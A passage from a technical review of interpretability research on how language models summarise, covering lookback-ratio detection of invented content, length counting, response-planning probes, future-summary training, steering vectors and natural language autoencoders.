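Preference training may strengthen the signal. *TrueBrief* (2026) combined lookback ratios with the word predictions that a model's middle layers would make, and used them to detect invented content in summaries by small models. Detection worked better on models that the researchers had fine-tuned to avoid inventing content, which they attribute to changes in the models' internal representations. If they are right, a detector's success on a tuned model may not reflect what the base model represented. The lookback ratio remains in use, and *LEMON* (2026), a method for monitoring new models through their attention maps, describes it as predictive of unsupported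 claims.

### Keeping count

A summary must also be short, and length is the part of the relation with the clearest internal mechanism. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied instruction-tuned models that shorten a single sentence by dropping its less important words. They trained a small network to estimate from the activations how many tokens of the summary the model had written so far. Using the output of the attention heads in the second layer of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the network explained 95% of the variation in this count when the prompt gave no target length and 99% when it did.

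That is a running count, which a model needs in order to stop in time, but it is not a plan. Position in the text is one of the simplest things for a transformer to track. The team got a more interesting result by multiplying a few of the units that best tracked length by positive or negative numbers. When the prompt stated the length of the source and the target, negative multiples made the summaries longer and positive ones made them shorter, without making them less informative. When the prompt gave no target, positive multiples did not shorten the summaries.

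Changing the units at only the first token of the summary was ineffective. It should have worked if the model set the summary's length at the start and stored it at that token. When the model stops seems to depend on a count it updates as it writes, although it could have stored a target length elsewhere, such as in the activations for the prompt.

### Predicting a response from its prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, argue that models plan whole responses in advance. They recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had produced anything, and trained small non-linear probes to predict features of the response. These included its length, the number of steps in a mathematics solution, the animal in a story and the answer the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. None of the tasks involved summarising.

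The probes beat chance on every property, in four base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Their predictions of length and number of steps were close to the true values for tuned models but only loosely correlated with them for base models. They predicted the story's animal and the final answer well for both kinds of model. Dong and colleagues infer that ordinary training gives models plans for content, but plans for structure need further training. When they asked the models to estimate the length of their own responses, the base models' estimates were unrelated to the actual lengths, and the tuned models' estimates were only slightly better.

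However, a probe can sometimes predict a response from activations that don't encode a plan for it. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" is likely to get a longer response than a request for a capital city, so a probe could predict length from an activation that recorded only the type of question. Similarly, a probe that predicted "this summary will mention the ferry" might be detecting only that the article is about a ferry.

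Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested the animal result causally. They repeated the probing experiment, in which a model reads the first sentence of a story and adds a sentence with a new animal. They then took two prompts that had led to different animals and copied the activations at the end of the first, in every layer, into the second. If those activations held the plan, the model should have switched to the first prompt's animal. It did so less than 10% of the time, and in most cases it kept the second prompt's original animal.

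The patch may have been too narrow. It covered one position, so the model could have recomputed the same animal from the rest of the prompt, just as it may have to form a task state more than once over a long answer. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that a plan might be spread over several features, and the patch was somewhat more successful in the one model that the earlier study had also used. But another reason to doubt that the model planned is that the words before the animal were usually too general to need a plan. For example, almost any animal could replace the fox in "a small, curious fox".

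### Planning a few words ahead

Hanna and Ameisen therefore define planning more strictly. A model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word or idea, and this representation causes the model both to produce that word or idea (forward planning) and to choose words that lead up to it (backward planning).

Their simplest example is "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the word after that is "accountant". Alibaba's Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters was right on more than 80% of the cases that needed "an", while the Qwen3 models with under 2 billion always wrote "a". To look for a plan, the team trained auxiliary networks that break activations into features, each ideally standing for one concept. Features for "accountant" were already active before the model wrote "an". Switching such features off made "an" less likely, and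 multiplying them by five corrected many of the smaller models' mistakes.

A model that starts a summary with "An explosion" has to look ahead by the same small distance, so it must already have settled on the explosion when it writes "An". The base versions of Qwen3 did slightly better on this task than the tuned versions, so the ability doesn't seem to need instruction tuning. However, nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what their training text contained. The tuned models did much better than the base models on a similar task that required "is" before "1" and "are" before larger numbers.

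The evidence for planning mostly disappears over longer distances. When the 14-billion-parameter model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for the sound of the rhyme were active at the end of the first line. Swapping them for features of another sound changed the rhyme about 40% of the time, so the model was planning the rhyme ahead. But the new words in the middle of the line did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the old words had, so the model was not choosing those words to lead to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare in these models. They also find that it increases with model size, and it may be more common in the much larger models of 2026.

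A model could summarise without planning far ahead. A news summary often begins with the main event, and a model that can identify that event can start there and then choose the next most important detail. Weak planning would matter more if the first sentence had to prepare for the last, or if the summary had to fit several equally important points into fifty words.

### Training a model to predict what is coming

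If next-token training gives a model little reason to plan, a different training target might help. In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict both the next token and a "future summary", which is a list of numbers describing the text still to come rather than a written summary. In the main version, it is an activation from a second model that reads documents backwards. The researchers did not test whether their models could summarise.

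A puzzle illustrates the weakness of ordinary training. Two chains of numbers start from the same point, one running 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the other 6, 7, 8, 9, 10. The model sees all the links in a jumbled order and has to write out the path to 5. Only the first step is hard, because it requires following the chain to its end. During training, the model always sees the correct path so far, so once "1" is there it can find "2" by looking up a single link. These lookups account for nearly all of the fall in loss, and the model gets very little practice at choosing the first step. Models trained only to predict the next token did badly on new puzzles of this type. Models that also had to predict which numbers lay ahead solved them perfectly.

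Summaries have some of the same structure as the puzzle. Once the model has written "In Port Ellis, a ferry", it can easily find "ran aground" in the article. Only choosing "ferry" required it to decide what mattered. The comparison is imperfect, since an article contains many clues to its main event and the puzzle provides none until the model has traced the whole chain.

The gains on real tasks were smaller and less consistent. The table gives results for models with 8 billion parameters, trained on the same trillion tokens. For mathematics and programming, a model passed a problem if any of its 16 attempts was correct.

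| Test | Next token only | With future summary |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, easier | 71.8% | 76.6% |
| Science questions, harder | 53.1% | 55.9% |
| School mathematics | 71.6% | 70.5% |
| Competition mathematics | 34.2% | 35.1% |
| Basic programming | 65.7% | 68.3% |
| Programming, stricter tests | 47.8% | 54.1% |

At 3 billion parameters, the new target helped on school mathematics but made little difference elsewhere. The results show that next-token training leaves something useful unlearned, but even those from the larger models don't establish that it is planning, let alone the kind of planning a summary needs. The biggest gains include multiple-choice science questions, which hardly call for a plan, and the team did not look for plans inside the models. The method also took about twice as much computation, because of the second model, and some of the benefit may come from learning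 from another network's activations, regardless of what those activations contain.

### Steering a summary

Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to a model's activations as it writes. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, used it to change the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries by 13 models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. To make a vector for positive sentiment, they took 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in sentiment, found the difference between the activations at the end of the two texts in each pair, and averaged these differences. They then added a multiple of this vector while the model summarised a conversation, a news article or a scientific paper.

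At moderate strengths, the steering vectors for topic, sentiment and readability changed the summaries as intended, and the summaries stayed about as close to the reference summaries as they were without steering. In the smallest Llama model, steering at strength 2 raised the measured focus on a chosen topic from 0.14 to 0.25, while asking for that topic in the prompt raised it only to 0.16. In larger models, asking in the prompt worked about as well as steering.

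Above a steering strength of about 2, the models began adding invented facts to the summaries that suited the direction of steering, such as cheerful details when steered towards positive sentiment. At greater strengths they repeated words associated with the vector until the text became incoherent. Steering for sentiment produced more invented facts than steering for readability, and it took stronger steering to make larger models fail in these ways.

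The topic result is the closest to a causal experiment on what a summary includes. It shows that a direction in the activations can change a summary's emphasis, but that direction represents a topic rather than importance. It would push a summary towards finance whether or not finance mattered in the article. Braun and colleagues measured focus by the summary's vocabulary, so some of the effect may be only a preference for financial words.

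The invented claims are harder to interpret. They could mean that the model doesn't check each claim against the source, since a model that did might stop when it ran out of cheerful facts. But they could also appear because a large enough steering vector takes the activations far outside their normal range, where any checking mechanism could fail along with everything else. Summaries steered just below the strength at which the writing collapses are more informative because they are still fluent. Researchers could run a probe for unsupported claims on those summaries to find out whether the model represents these claims as unsupported but writes them anyway.

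### Putting activations into words

Probes and steering vectors require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. Anthropic has developed a method that produces a description of an activation in ordinary English, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a short description. Another, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. The team trains them together to make the difference between the original h and the reconstruction ĥ as small as possible:

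error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

After training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before it began the second line, the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended on "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were garbled.

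For summarising, one could generate a description of the activation at "TL;DR:" after each version of the Port Ellis article and see which event the description puts first. This would not require training a probe for salience or labelling sentences. The descriptions might also show that the model represented something else entirely, such as which news outlet it was imitating.

However, the verbaliser's descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model has read. For a passage on Korean royal history, for example, one description named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. A summary depends on details as well as themes, so "the text is about an accident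 at sea" would be more trustworthy but less useful than "two people died".

A more serious difficulty is that the verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it may draw conclusions that the activation does not contain. Its training makes this worse here, because the team first taught it to write summaries. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and list the features most important for predicting what comes next, then trained the verbaliser to produce those lists from activations. If the activation at "TL;DR:" held only the facts that a ferry ran aground, two people died and a fire caused delays, the verbaliser could have added the judgement that the deaths mattered most.

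One way round this is to edit the description. In another of the team's experiments, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering the model with the edited version made it give odd numbers more often, even though the edit did not mention odd numbers. A researcher could do the same with an article by changing "the main event is the grounding" to "the grounding is a minor detail" and leaving every fact in place. If the model then wrote an accurate summary about the fire, its activations would have to represent importance separately from the events.
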